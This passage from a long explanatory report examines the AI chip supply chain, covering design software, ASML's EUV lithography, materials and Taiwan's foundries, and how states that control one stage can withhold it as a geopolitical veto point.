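# The multinational AI chip supply chain and the power of states to withhold their part of it

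## What a veto point is and why AI chips have several

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models, packaged together with its memory. The best known are the data-centre chips of the American company Nvidia. No country makes the most advanced ones alone. The design comes from the United States, the machine that prints the circuits from the Netherlands, the finished silicon from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea. A government with authority over one of these contributions may therefore be able to stop everyone else's output. This power has been a central instrument in the rivalry between the United States and China since October 2022, when the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

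### The stages, in order

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows an accelerator from its first specification to the data centre, in roughly this sequence:

1. Engineers work with electronic design automation (EDA) software, the programs for designing a chip and checking it before manufacture, and the United States leads here through Synopsys and Cadence.
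2. A chip designer, usually Nvidia or its rival AMD, both American, draws up the accelerator itself.
3. Equipment makers build the factory's machines: ASML in the Netherlands is the only source of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest circuit patterns, while American and Japanese firms supply much of the rest.
4. Materials companies, above all in Japan, provide the silicon wafers and the photoresists, which are light-sensitive coatings.
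5. A foundry, meaning a company that manufactures chips for other firms to their designs, makes the processor, and the leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.
6. Memory makers stack chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor with data quickly, and South Korea leads through SK hynix and Samsung.
7. Packaging plants, chiefly in Taiwan, join processor and memory on a shared base so that they work as one device; TSMC calls its version CoWoS.
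8. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, mount the packages on boards and build the servers.

This sequence is slightly simplified, since memory is made in parallel with the processor. It also leaves out many steps and materials. Marciniak cites estimates that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

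### How production came to be split

For the industry's first few decades, a typical chip company designed its chips and made them in its own factories. TSMC, which opened in 1987, offered to manufacture chips for any designer and sold none of its own. Designers then no longer needed their own factories, and the industry calls firms without them "fabless".

Cost also pushed chip firms to specialize. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars before it sells any wafers, and it is profitable only if it runs near capacity. One designer rarely has enough orders to fill a factory, but a foundry can combine orders from many. The busiest foundry also learns fastest what goes wrong in production, which brings it more customers. Suppliers of machines and materials specialized too, spending decades on one kind of tool or one family of chemicals. ASML itself depends on outside specialists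 for optics and lasers.

The result is a sharp division of labour among countries. OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* describes how economies specialise in particular segments and how critical inputs come from a few regions. The United States, for example, has 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and reusable circuit designs, and 47% of manufacturing equipment, but only 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging, according to industry figures in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

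States' leverage over the AI chip supply chain arose without anyone planning it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that such leverage emerges as a by-product when companies seeking efficiency build networks with a few dominant hubs, and governments later discover that they have authority over those hubs. Once such a network exists, an individual firm gains little by leaving it, because its suppliers and customers stay behind.

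### Four tests

A chokepoint is a stage with one supplier or very few. A veto point is a stage that a state can actually use to stop others, which is a stronger condition. A chokepoint becomes a veto point only if it passes four tests:

1. Others need the stage.
2. They cannot replace it within the time that matters.
3. A state has authority over it.
4. Refusing costs that state less than it expects to gain.

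Need is the easiest to establish for AI chips, because the stages complement one another and the scarcest input limits output. A factory with the best lithography machine but no inspection tools cannot run a production line, and a finished processor without memory beside it is useless for training a model.

How much a refusal matters depends on how long replacement takes and what the refusal is meant to achieve. A refusal that hurts for six months could decide a military crisis but barely affect a ten-year industrial contest. According to Marciniak, the time needed for replacement depends on the cost of switching, how long a customer takes to approve a new supplier's product for its line, the stocks in hand, and how long it takes to build new capacity. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) apply the same reasoning to ASML, writing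 that a threat to withhold its machines from China is effective only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes. They add that targets also adapt before a threat is made. A country that expects a refusal will start on replacements early, so a government can lose some of its leverage just by seeming likely to refuse.

According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction. Having the factory on its soil is therefore not enough to give a state authority over it. The United States and its European allies together could force SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, to cut off a country's banks. The United States also had jurisdiction over many of the internet's hubs and could oblige companies to hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions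 for ordering another country's removal from the network. Where several states share control of a stage of the supply chain, they have to agree before any of them can close it.

What a state would lose by refusing is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A state that withholds its stage loses sales, gives its customers a reason to fund a competitor, and invites retaliation from whoever controls the stages its own industry depends on. The government weighs these losses against a gain it only expects, and a new government or a war can suddenly change that expectation. The same stage may therefore be a veto point one year and only a chokepoint the next, even if no factory has changed. Farrell and Newman's two conditions deal mainly with whether a state is able to refuse, but for AI chips, whether it would want to may decide most cases.

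That is because so many stages meet the other three conditions at once. Each is necessary, slow to replace and largely within the reach of one or two governments, so the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could each halt production by withholding their part. But each also needs the others. Taiwan's foundries run on foreign machines, software and materials, and South Korea's memory plants rely on imported equipment and chemicals. Marciniak calls the arrangement asymmetric interdependence and warns against describing any country's position as supremacy.

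### Why market share misleads

Suppose one country makes 60% of the world's server cabinets, and another makes a coating that accounts for a few dollars of each accelerator's cost. If the first country bans exports, the shortage ends after two months, because cabinets are mostly sheet metal and manufacturers elsewhere can add shifts and buy more steel. If the second country bans exports of its coating, chip factories have three months' stock, but a substitute needs fifteen months of trials before any of them will risk using it in production, so output stops for a year.

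The cabinet maker had by far the larger share but failed the test because buyers could replace its cabinets. The coating maker passed, and the coating's low price helped because the country lost very little revenue by refusing to supply it. The numbers are invented, but this can happen in practice. Marciniak points out that a cheap chemical can hold up a whole factory if it must be exceptionally pure and customers take a long time to approve it.

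Real statistics on chipmaking capacity can mislead in the same way. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, found that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's capacity for making chips on wafers. That figure doesn't show which of them can withhold AI chips, because a plant set up for power chips or analog chips (which handle continuous signals such as sound) cannot switch to advanced processors or memory. A country could lead the world in total capacity and still have no hold on AI accelerators.

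A state with a small share of the chip trade can still have power over it. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, calculated that the United States accounted for just 13% of world trade in assembled chips in 2019. Washington nonetheless cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips that China could not make for itself. They attribute this to American strength in chip design, which gave the government leverage over chips that other countries manufactured and sold. Trade figures for finished chips don't capture that leverage. The case is good evidence that a state can deny access despite a small share of the final market, but weaker evidence about what denial achieves, since a company that loses its supplier may find another or build its own.

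### Where the idea comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman developed the first modern theory of the idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which he wrote in 1941 and 1942 and published in 1945. He wanted to explain how Germany had used commerce to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. As Clayton and colleagues summarize it, he argued that differences in the size and make-up of countries' trade create differences in power. Adam Smith had also seen the danger, but he expected free trade to remove it by spreading commerce across so many small channels that losing any one would hardly matter. Hirschman doubted this, and the trade in AI chips supports his doubt, since open markets produced one source of EUV machines and three major makers of HBM.

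Hirschman also described what he called the supply effect, where a state uses trade to build up stocks and moves its purchases towards reliable partners so that others have less power over it. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a commentary on interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today in efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors and stockpile rare earths.

Economists largely neglected this side of Hirschman's book for decades, but political scientists took it up. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the one that depends less has power over the other. They distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted as far as it can. A veto point requires vulnerability, at least over the period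 in question, so the power to cause a price shock that buyers can escape by changing suppliers is not enough.

Farrell and Newman moved the analysis from pairs of countries to whole networks. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines their concept as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing so. A state can limit or penalise other parties' use of a hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, or use its access to the hub to gather information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. Their leading example of the chokepoint effect is the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed in 2018, which reached foreign companies with no presence in America because they relied on the American financial system. For chips,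 the closest equivalent to a panopticon is probably an export licensing office, which learns from applications who wants to buy what.

Keohane and Nye expected imbalances in global networks to shrink as new hubs appeared and gaps filled in. Farrell and Newman think that hubs reinforce themselves, but they limit the claim to the short and medium term, so the disagreement is partly about timescale. A veto can last for years and still prompt others to develop alternatives that eventually end it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the infrastructure for international communications, including the undersea telegraph cables, and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

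It is fair to ask how well the theory fits chips, because Farrell and Newman tested it on bank messaging and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing. They also excluded ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers. Banks join SWIFT because other banks are on it, but chip designers go to TSMC because it makes better chips, so a better factory elsewhere could in principle win their business. Beaumier and Cartwright applied the theory to semiconductors by treating design, materials, equipment and assembled chips as four connected networks, and a country can be strong in one network but marginal in another.

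### What the evidence can show

Industrial records show who can make what, but they are incomplete. The OECD database covers 1,433 chip factories but leaves out design and packaging. Trade statistics show what crosses borders. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* uses them to show that the leading exporter differs across 75 types of chip and that nine countries dominate trade in materials and equipment. Trade statistics can miss who owns the know-how, which may be why Beaumier and Cartwright place the United States at the margin in equipment while Evertiq puts its share at 47%. Laws show what authority a state has, and company accounts show lost sales. Only case histories show directly whether a state will refuse, but there are few of them, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the refusal. Economic models rely on assumptions to estimate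 that. Statistical studies of trade and war draw on far more cases, but most of those cases concern trade in general. Clayton and colleagues say researchers still need credible causal evidence on the effects of economic threats.

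## How AI chips are designed and what machines and materials they need

A foundry needs a finished design, dozens of kinds of machines and a steady supply of very pure chemicals, gases and metals before it can start on a wafer. Market shares for design, machines and materials are usually assigned to countries by company headquarters, which can obscure where the work happens. ASML's sales count as Dutch, for example, but it also manufactures in Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The government of the headquarters country can give the company orders, but the government of a country where it has a factory can also stop goods from leaving that factory.

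### Designing the processor

The design of an accelerator starts with a specification of how much arithmetic it must do, how much memory it needs and how fast it must exchange data with neighbouring chips. Engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language and run simulations for months to find mistakes. Software then turns the description into billions of transistors, places them and routes the wires between them. After final checks on timing and layout, the designer sends the files to the foundry. A mistake found later can delay the chip by months and require a new set of masks, the patterned plates the foundry uses to print each layer. A set for the most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars.

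Nvidia and AMD sell their accelerators to any buyer that export rules allow. The large cloud companies also design chips for their own data centres, including Google's tensor processing units, Amazon's Trainium chips and Microsoft's Maia chips. Broadcom helps customers such as Google turn a processor plan into a design that a foundry can manufacture, and supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip. All these companies have their headquarters in the United States, though many of their engineers work elsewhere. Amazon's chip team, for instance, grew out of an Israeli start-up.

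Nvidia is hard to displace largely because of software. Programmers have spent almost two decades writing AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a rival has to build chips that run that code or persuade programmers to rewrite it. Even so, Google was using its own accelerator in 2015, and Huawei designs accelerators in China. The United States can therefore hurt a country by denying it Nvidia's chips for as long as the alternatives are worse, but it cannot stop others from designing their own. The American designers also all lack factories of their own and depend chiefly on TSMC to make their chips.

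### Licensed circuits and design software

Most chip designers license some ready-made circuit blocks, which the industry calls core intellectual property, rather than draw every circuit themselves. The best-known licensor is Arm, which is based in Cambridge, England, and mostly owned by SoftBank of Japan. An accelerator's arithmetic units are usually the designer's own work, but the general-purpose processor that sends them work often uses Arm technology, as Nvidia's Grace does. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's survey of little-noticed chokepoints for the Emerging Technology Observatory, gives the United States 52% of the market for core intellectual property and Britain, meaning Arm, 43%. A company that lost access to Arm could switch to RISC-V, a processor standard that anyone may use without a licence, but it would have to adapt its software and test everything again.

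EDA software is more concentrated. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have nearly the whole market, and Lin puts the American share at 96%. Siemens is German, so that figure makes sense only if it counts Siemens's design-software business, formerly Mentor Graphics of Oregon, as American. The industry's own figure for the American share is 68%, which is lower because it also covers licensed circuits, including those sold by Arm, a British company. Lin's data date from roughly 2019 to 2021, but the same three companies still lead.

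A rival could write a program that places and routes transistors. The harder part is getting the result right for a particular factory. Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a confidential package that contains:

- measurements of how its transistors behave at different voltages and temperatures,
- rules on how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to the next,
- libraries of small standard circuits that it has already tested.

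The EDA companies build their programs around this kit while the foundry is still developing the process, and the foundry certifies that the programs correctly predict how its chips will behave. Foundries share early data with EDA companies whose tools their customers already use, so a newcomer struggles to get the data it needs to win those customers.

The foundry's design kit also ties the chip to that foundry. A design for TSMC's process uses TSMC's transistors, wire spacings and standard circuits. To move it to Samsung, engineers can keep the description of what the chip does, but they have to repeat the physical layout, license versions of other companies' circuit blocks that suit Samsung's process, check the timing again and pay for new masks. That can easily take a year. Companies therefore tend to change foundries between generations of chips, as Nvidia did when it had one generation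 of gaming chips made at Samsung and the next at TSMC. If Taiwan's output stopped, the finished designs would be of little immediate use to a foundry elsewhere.

The United States can block access to chip design software, but only imperfectly. Lin notes that software and circuit designs are easier to transfer and use than factory equipment, which may make chip design hard to control over the long term. An engineer with an installed copy can often keep using it, legally or not. A refusal hurts most when the target wants to design chips for a new manufacturing process, because old software lacks the foundry's data for that process.

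### How lithography sets the size of a circuit

A chip consists of many layers, and the foundry builds each one through much the same cycle. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes the steps. Machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat the film with photoresist. The lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist, and baking and developing fix it. Etching then removes the material that the resist leaves exposed, ions may alter the electrical properties of what remains, and a last step strips off the resist. A chip can take up to six months and hundreds of such steps to make.

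The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ stands for everything else engineers can improve in the process. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, close to the practical limit, they print features of about 43 nanometres. At the same k₁, EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, prints features of about 12 nanometres at an NA of 0.33, and about 7 nanometres in ASML's newest machines, which have an NA of 0.55.

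Chipmakers can print features smaller than the DUV limit by splitting one dense pattern across several exposures. Each extra exposure adds masks and process steps and increases the risk of misaligned layers. A country without EUV can therefore still make fairly advanced processors, but each working one costs more.

### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine prints a pattern in the following steps:

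1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber about 50,000 times a second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A far stronger one then turns it into plasma, which gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it to further mirrors that shape the beam. Lenses would not work, because glass absorbs EUV light. So does air, hence the vacuum.
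4. The beam reflects off the mask, which is itself a mirror with the pattern for one layer laid on it in light-absorbing material.
5. More mirrors shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer.
6. The light changes the chemistry of the photoresist where it lands, so that a developer can wash part of it away and leave the pattern behind.

The wafer then moves a short distance and the machine prints the next chip. ASML's current main model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour.

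Each mirror in an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections, and the light source has to be powerful enough to make up for the loss. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth. If one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre tall.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in DUV machines, which still print most chip layers. In Lin's older data, Nikon makes 9% of immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, and 43% of a simpler type that uses the same laser. ASML makes the rest of both. Japan and the Netherlands would therefore both have to withhold DUV machines to cut off supply, whereas withholding ASML's machines is enough to cut off EUV.

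ASML's own history is the best guide to how long a copy would take. It introduced its line of EUV production machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, after many years of earlier research. The 0.55 NA machine builds on that experience, yet ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the company worked on it for almost ten years before delivering one to full specification in 2025. ASML expects chipmakers to start using it for high-volume production in 2027. A newcomer might move faster, because it could learn from ASML's patents and hire its former staff, and would know from the start that the method works. But it would have to find or create suppliers for the parts that ASML buys.

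### Who supplies ASML

About 80% of the bill of materials for ASML's machines comes from outside suppliers, and around 900 companies provide parts for its products. Many parts have a single source, especially in EUV machines, where ASML says a second supplier often makes no economic sense.

ASML's most important supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, the only supplier of the lenses, mirrors and other optics for ASML's lithography machines. Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells its investors that if Zeiss ended the relationship or stopped producing for a long time, ASML would in effect have to stop doing business. ASML owns almost a quarter of Carl Zeiss SMT and has an exclusive arrangement with it, so neither company has much reason to leave.

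Trumpf, a German family company near Stuttgart, builds the high-power laser that hits the tin. The rest of the light source comes from the United States. ASML bought Cymer, a light-source company in San Diego, in 2013 because weak light sources were holding up EUV development, and it still develops and builds the sources there. ASML's plant in Wilton, Connecticut, makes other important modules, and its Berlin factory makes parts such as the clamps that hold wafers flat. ASML assembles the main modules and tests the machine in the Netherlands.

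Germany and the United States could each halt EUV production, even though the only company that makes the machines, ASML, is Dutch. ASML owns the San Diego business that makes the light sources, but this would not protect it much, because the American government could block their export and a replacement plant elsewhere would need the same engineers. The Netherlands has the clearest power over the finished machines but cannot build them without the other two countries. This is a large part of why bans on ASML's sales have involved the American government as well as the Dutch.

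### Output and the order book

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025, four of them with the higher NA, compared with 44 in 2024. Sales differ slightly from annual output because ASML sometimes ships a machine before final testing and books the sale only when the customer accepts it.

Printing capacity is also growing faster than the number of machines. The NXE:3800E processes 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it, and ASML upgrades older machines in customers' factories. A customer can therefore add capacity without a new machine, but only if ASML supplies the upgrade.

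ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about nineteen months of system sales at the 2025 rate. The backlog is the value of system orders that ASML has accepted in writing but not yet counted as sales, and it excludes routine service. EUV machines made up €25.5 billion of the backlog, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*.

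Demand has since exceeded ASML's plans. In January 2026 the company forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, and by October it had raised the forecast to €44 billion to €45 billion. It plans to increase capacity for 0.33 NA EUV and immersion DUV machines by 30% in 2027 and is considering a further 30% in 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company thinks even these increases will not meet demand in either year, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

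The Netherlands has less to lose from blocking a sale when ASML's order book is full. If another customer is waiting for the machine, ASML mostly loses time and some bargaining power. ASML can also absorb losses more easily now, because its quarterly profit rose from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). But customers in China still accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and buyers elsewhere may not want the older DUV models that many Chinese customers order. Blocking the sale of a scarce machine therefore costs much less than blocking all sales to a country.

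### Tools for deposition, etching, coating and inspection

A lithography machine only creates a pattern in photoresist. Other machines deposit the films, etch them and check the result. The table gives the shares Lin reports for some of these tools, based on data from about 2019 to 2021.

| Tool | What it does | Leading suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma deposition | Forms thin films from reactive gases | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 91% |
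| Electrochemical coating | Lays down metal such as copper wiring | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 100% |
| Rapid thermal processing | Heats a wafer briefly to alter or repair a layer | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco (US) | 90% |
| Tube-based diffusion and deposition | Treats batches of wafers in a furnace | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 84% |
| Resist processing | Coats wafers with photoresist and develops it | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
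| Conductor etching | Carves silicon and metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 84% |
| Dielectric etching | Carves insulating layers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 60% |
| Electron-beam mask writing | Draws the pattern on a mask | JEOL, NuFlare (Japan) | 91% |

These shares appear to be based on where each toolmaker has its headquarters, regardless of who owns it or where its factories are. Mattson counts as American because it is based in California, but its parent company is in Beijing. Applied Materials and Lam Research do much of their manufacturing in Singapore and Malaysia. The American position depends heavily on engineering knowledge and on laws that apply to American technology abroad.

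Inspection tools find defects early enough to correct the process. KLA of California is the leading supplier, and Lasertec of Japan makes the machines that examine EUV masks with EUV light. ASML sells inspection equipment too.

The physics of deposition and etching is less difficult than that of ASML's lithography machines, and several companies have mastered it. A new maker of these tools is held back instead by chipmakers' reluctance to switch. A chipmaker tunes each tool over months until hundreds of steps work together, and changing one tool may alter the results of later steps. Chipmakers rarely take that risk on a line that already makes good chips. A new factory has less to lose by trying a new supplier, and a factory that cannot buy the foreign tool has to use an alternative.

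Chinese toolmakers have gained ground under these conditions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, which uses 2024 figures, shows notable Chinese gains since 2019 in polishing, dry etching and deposition, although Lin had expected newer data to bring no dramatic swings. Lithography is still the main constraint on China. The American and Japanese shares in the table are probably too high now for etching and deposition, and these tools look like weaker veto points than EUV over five or ten years.

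Over a year or two they may be just as strong, since a leading factory cannot replace them quickly either. Japan could block the coating step, and the United States could block much of deposition and etching. But if only one country refused to supply, the other's companies might take some of the lost business where their products overlap, as Tokyo Electron's and Lam Research's do in dielectric etching.

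### Spare parts and service

A state keeps some power over machines after their sale because they need continued maintenance. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, many working in or near customers' factories. They install machines, replace worn parts and keep the machines aligned within tolerance. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales, and €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

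EUV machines need this help more than most. Tin gradually dirties the collector mirror, parts of the light source wear out, and a small drift in any module can spoil the pattern. Many replacement parts are made only by the original suppliers, so a factory that owns an EUV machine still depends on Zeiss and the light-source maker in San Diego.

It is uncertain how long an EUV machine would run without ASML, because no government has cut off service to a leading EUV factory. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past thirty years are still in use, which suggests that simpler equipment could last a long time. ASML acknowledges that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies, and a chipmaker could also strip some machines for parts to keep others working. But ASML has had to redesign electronics and reverse-engineer parts of its own PAS 5500, a model from the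 early 1990s, as suppliers dropped components and experienced engineers retired. An outsider would have to do similar work on a far more complicated machine without the drawings.

If suppliers stopped servicing chipmaking machines, output would probably fall in stages, with the most advanced layers failing first. This would take effect more slowly than a ban on finished chips, but it would affect factories that already have all the machines they need.

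### Wafers and photoresists

The silicon wafer becomes part of the chip. To make wafers, producers melt very pure silicon, draw it into a single crystal, slice it and polish the slices until they are almost perfectly flat. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the largest suppliers, followed by GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. These companies also have large plants abroad, including in the United States and Singapore. Lin describes crystal furnaces and cutting tools as relatively simple and cheap, so a newcomer can buy the equipment, but reaching the necessary purity and flatness and winning customers' approval takes longer. Most chipmakers could survive one country's refusal to sell wafers because there are several suppliers in friendly countries, although losing Japan would leave a severe shortage.

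The factory strips photoresist off the wafer after etching, so none of it remains in the chip. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, dominate the market for advanced photoresists. An EUV resist has to react to very little light, hold a sharp edge and contain almost no metal impurities, and improving one of these properties often worsens another. The supplier and the chipmaker adjust the formula together for a particular layer, so a rival product with the same specifications may still ruin wafers. Resist also keeps for only months, which limits how much a chipmaker can stockpile in case Japan cuts off supply. Over a period of about a year, withholding resist may be Japan's most effective way to block chip production.

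Japan is also strong in advanced photomasks, with a 53% share according to Lin, compared with 40% for the United States and 7% for Taiwan. The blank plates for EUV masks come almost entirely from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. Every new chip design needs its own set of masks, although masks do not become part of the chip either.

### Gases

Some gases leave material in the chip. Tungsten hexafluoride, for example, breaks down on the wafer and deposits the tungsten that connects transistors to the wiring above. Other gases help the machines work. Nitrogen trifluoride cleans deposition chambers, helium carries heat away from wafers, and hydrogen keeps tin from building up on EUV mirrors. Neon makes up most of the gas in a DUV machine's laser and helps it produce light.

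Before 2022, Ukraine purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used, much of it from Russian steelworks. The Russian invasion stopped that supply and prices soared, but chip production continued because companies drew on stocks, recycled neon from their lasers and bought from purifiers in Asia. Neon is present in air everywhere, so only purification capacity was scarce, and others could build more of it. Helium is harder to replace because it comes from a limited number of natural gas fields. The United States and Qatar have historically been the largest producers.

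### Gallium, germanium, tungsten and rare earths

China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and most of its refined germanium, mined tungsten and refined rare earths. These shares are based on where the material is produced, not where the producer is headquartered. The four materials have very different roles in an AI chip.

Processors contain hardly any gallium. It is used in the lasers of optical links between servers and in some of the converters that supply the servers with power. A shortage would therefore delay data-centre equipment before it delayed processor production. Processors do contain minute amounts of germanium, which chipmakers mix with silicon in some transistors so that current flows more easily. Germanium is also used in the optical fibre that connects data centres.

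Tungsten stays in the chip as tiny metal plugs and wires. Manufacturers have started to use molybdenum for some of these, but switching an existing process from one metal to the other requires new tools and months of testing. Each chip contains so little tungsten that a modest stock would last a factory a long time, provided that someone outside China can turn the metal into a gas pure enough for chipmaking.

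Chipmaking uses rare earths mostly in its machines. Neodymium and dysprosium go into the strong permanent magnets of the motors that move wafers, yttrium compounds protect the walls of etching chambers, and cerium oxide is a polishing powder. If supplies stopped, factories could keep running their existing machines for a while, but toolmakers would struggle to build new ones.

China's hold on these materials comes more from refining than from natural deposits. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production, and other countries have given up making it because Chinese gallium was cheaper. They could start again, but a plant takes years to build and might lose its customers as soon as China lowered its price. A government would probably have to guarantee purchases before anyone invested.

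Buyers can prepare for supply restrictions in advance. In early 2024, ASML began planning for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, focusing on the magnets in its machines. When China introduced new controls in 2025, ASML reported no material effect on its customers. China later suspended its restrictions for a year, so ASML's preparations were never tested by a long interruption. But magnets keep for many years, so a toolmaker with warning can stockpile them, an option that a buyer of photoresist lacks.

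## How wafers become working AI servers

Nvidia's newest accelerator in late 2026 is Rubin. The company sells it mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 general-purpose Vera processors. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that the platform was moving into full production at more than 350 factories in 30 countries. The first racks shipped in the autumn. They brought in $20 billion in a single quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

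Most of the 350 factories make parts that other companies could supply, such as cables, pumps and metal frames. But the processor, its memory and the package that joins them come from a few plants, nearly all in Taiwan and South Korea.

### The route of one accelerator

Nvidia does not publish the route of any single chip, and it buys many parts from more than one supplier. A Rubin accelerator with SK hynix memory, bound for an American data centre by way of a Mexican server plant, would probably cross these borders:

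1. **Japan to Taiwan.** A company such as Shin-Etsu ships a blank silicon wafer to TSMC, which makes the processor on it.
2. **Taiwan to South Korea.** TSMC also makes the base chip that sits under each stack of memory, and sends it to SK hynix.
3. **South Korea to Taiwan.** SK hynix builds the stack and sends the finished memory back.
4. **Japan to Taiwan.** A company such as Ibiden supplies the substrate, a small, dense circuit board that goes under the package. Plants in Taiwan then join the parts and test them.
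5. **Taiwan to Mexico.** Foxconn or a competitor builds the accelerator into a server.
6. **Mexico to the United States.** The server travels to the data centre.

Five of the six border crossings are into or out of Taiwan. Using Samsung's memory would remove one crossing, because Samsung makes its own base chips in South Korea.

### Making the processor

TSMC makes Rubin's processor with its 3-nanometre process, a generation name that does not match any measurement on the chip. The factory builds billions of transistors in the silicon and then lays more than a dozen levels of metal wiring over them, repeating the cycle of deposition, printing, etching and inspection for each layer.

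A leading-edge wafer usually spends three to five months in the factory, partly because it waits for the same machines dozens of times. Spending more money does little to shorten that time. If a blockade or an export ban stopped the factory, wafers started after it reopened would take months to yield chips, and some of the wafers left half-finished by the stoppage might have to be scrapped.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model relates it to the area of the chip, A, and the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, D:

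Y = e^(−A × D)

If D is 0.1, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a yield of about 90%, but a chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of only 45%. A less experienced factory with twice as many defects would have a yield of 20% for the large chip, even with identical machines. Each Rubin accelerator contains two processor chips of roughly 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. These yields are only an illustration, because TSMC keeps its defect rates secret. Nvidia can also still use many imperfect chips by switching off the faulty parts. A wafer has room for about 60 of these large chips, so a rack of 72 accelerators takes about two and a half wafers even if every chip works.

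### Why the work is in Taiwan

Taiwan has more than 78% of the global foundry market, according to *Taiwan at the Core* by Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore. That figure covers both old and new types of chip and probably includes Taiwanese companies' foreign plants, so it doesn't show how many advanced chips come from the island. An often-quoted figure of 92% is for advanced capacity, but it dates from 2019, before TSMC had a factory in Arizona. All of Rubin's processors come from Taiwan, because TSMC does not yet run a 3-nanometre factory anywhere else.

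TSMC has two serious rivals in advanced processors. Samsung makes 2-nanometre phone processors in South Korea, and Intel makes its own processors in Arizona on its 18A process. Nvidia could not quickly move Rubin to either. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that changing foundry takes about five years. Wei has an interest in making the switch sound hard, but five years is plausible for the whole process, in which a customer studies a future technology, tries it on test chips and waits for the foundry to build capacity. Redoing a finished design for a factory with spare capacity takes much less time, perhaps a year.

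### Stacking the memory

The chips in high-bandwidth memory are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker etches thousands of holes into each DRAM wafer, fills them with copper and grinds down the back until the wafer is thinner than a human hair. It then cuts out the chips and stacks them, usually twelve high, on a base chip that manages the flow of data between the memory and the processor. Solder bumps connect the copper columns in each layer to those in the next.

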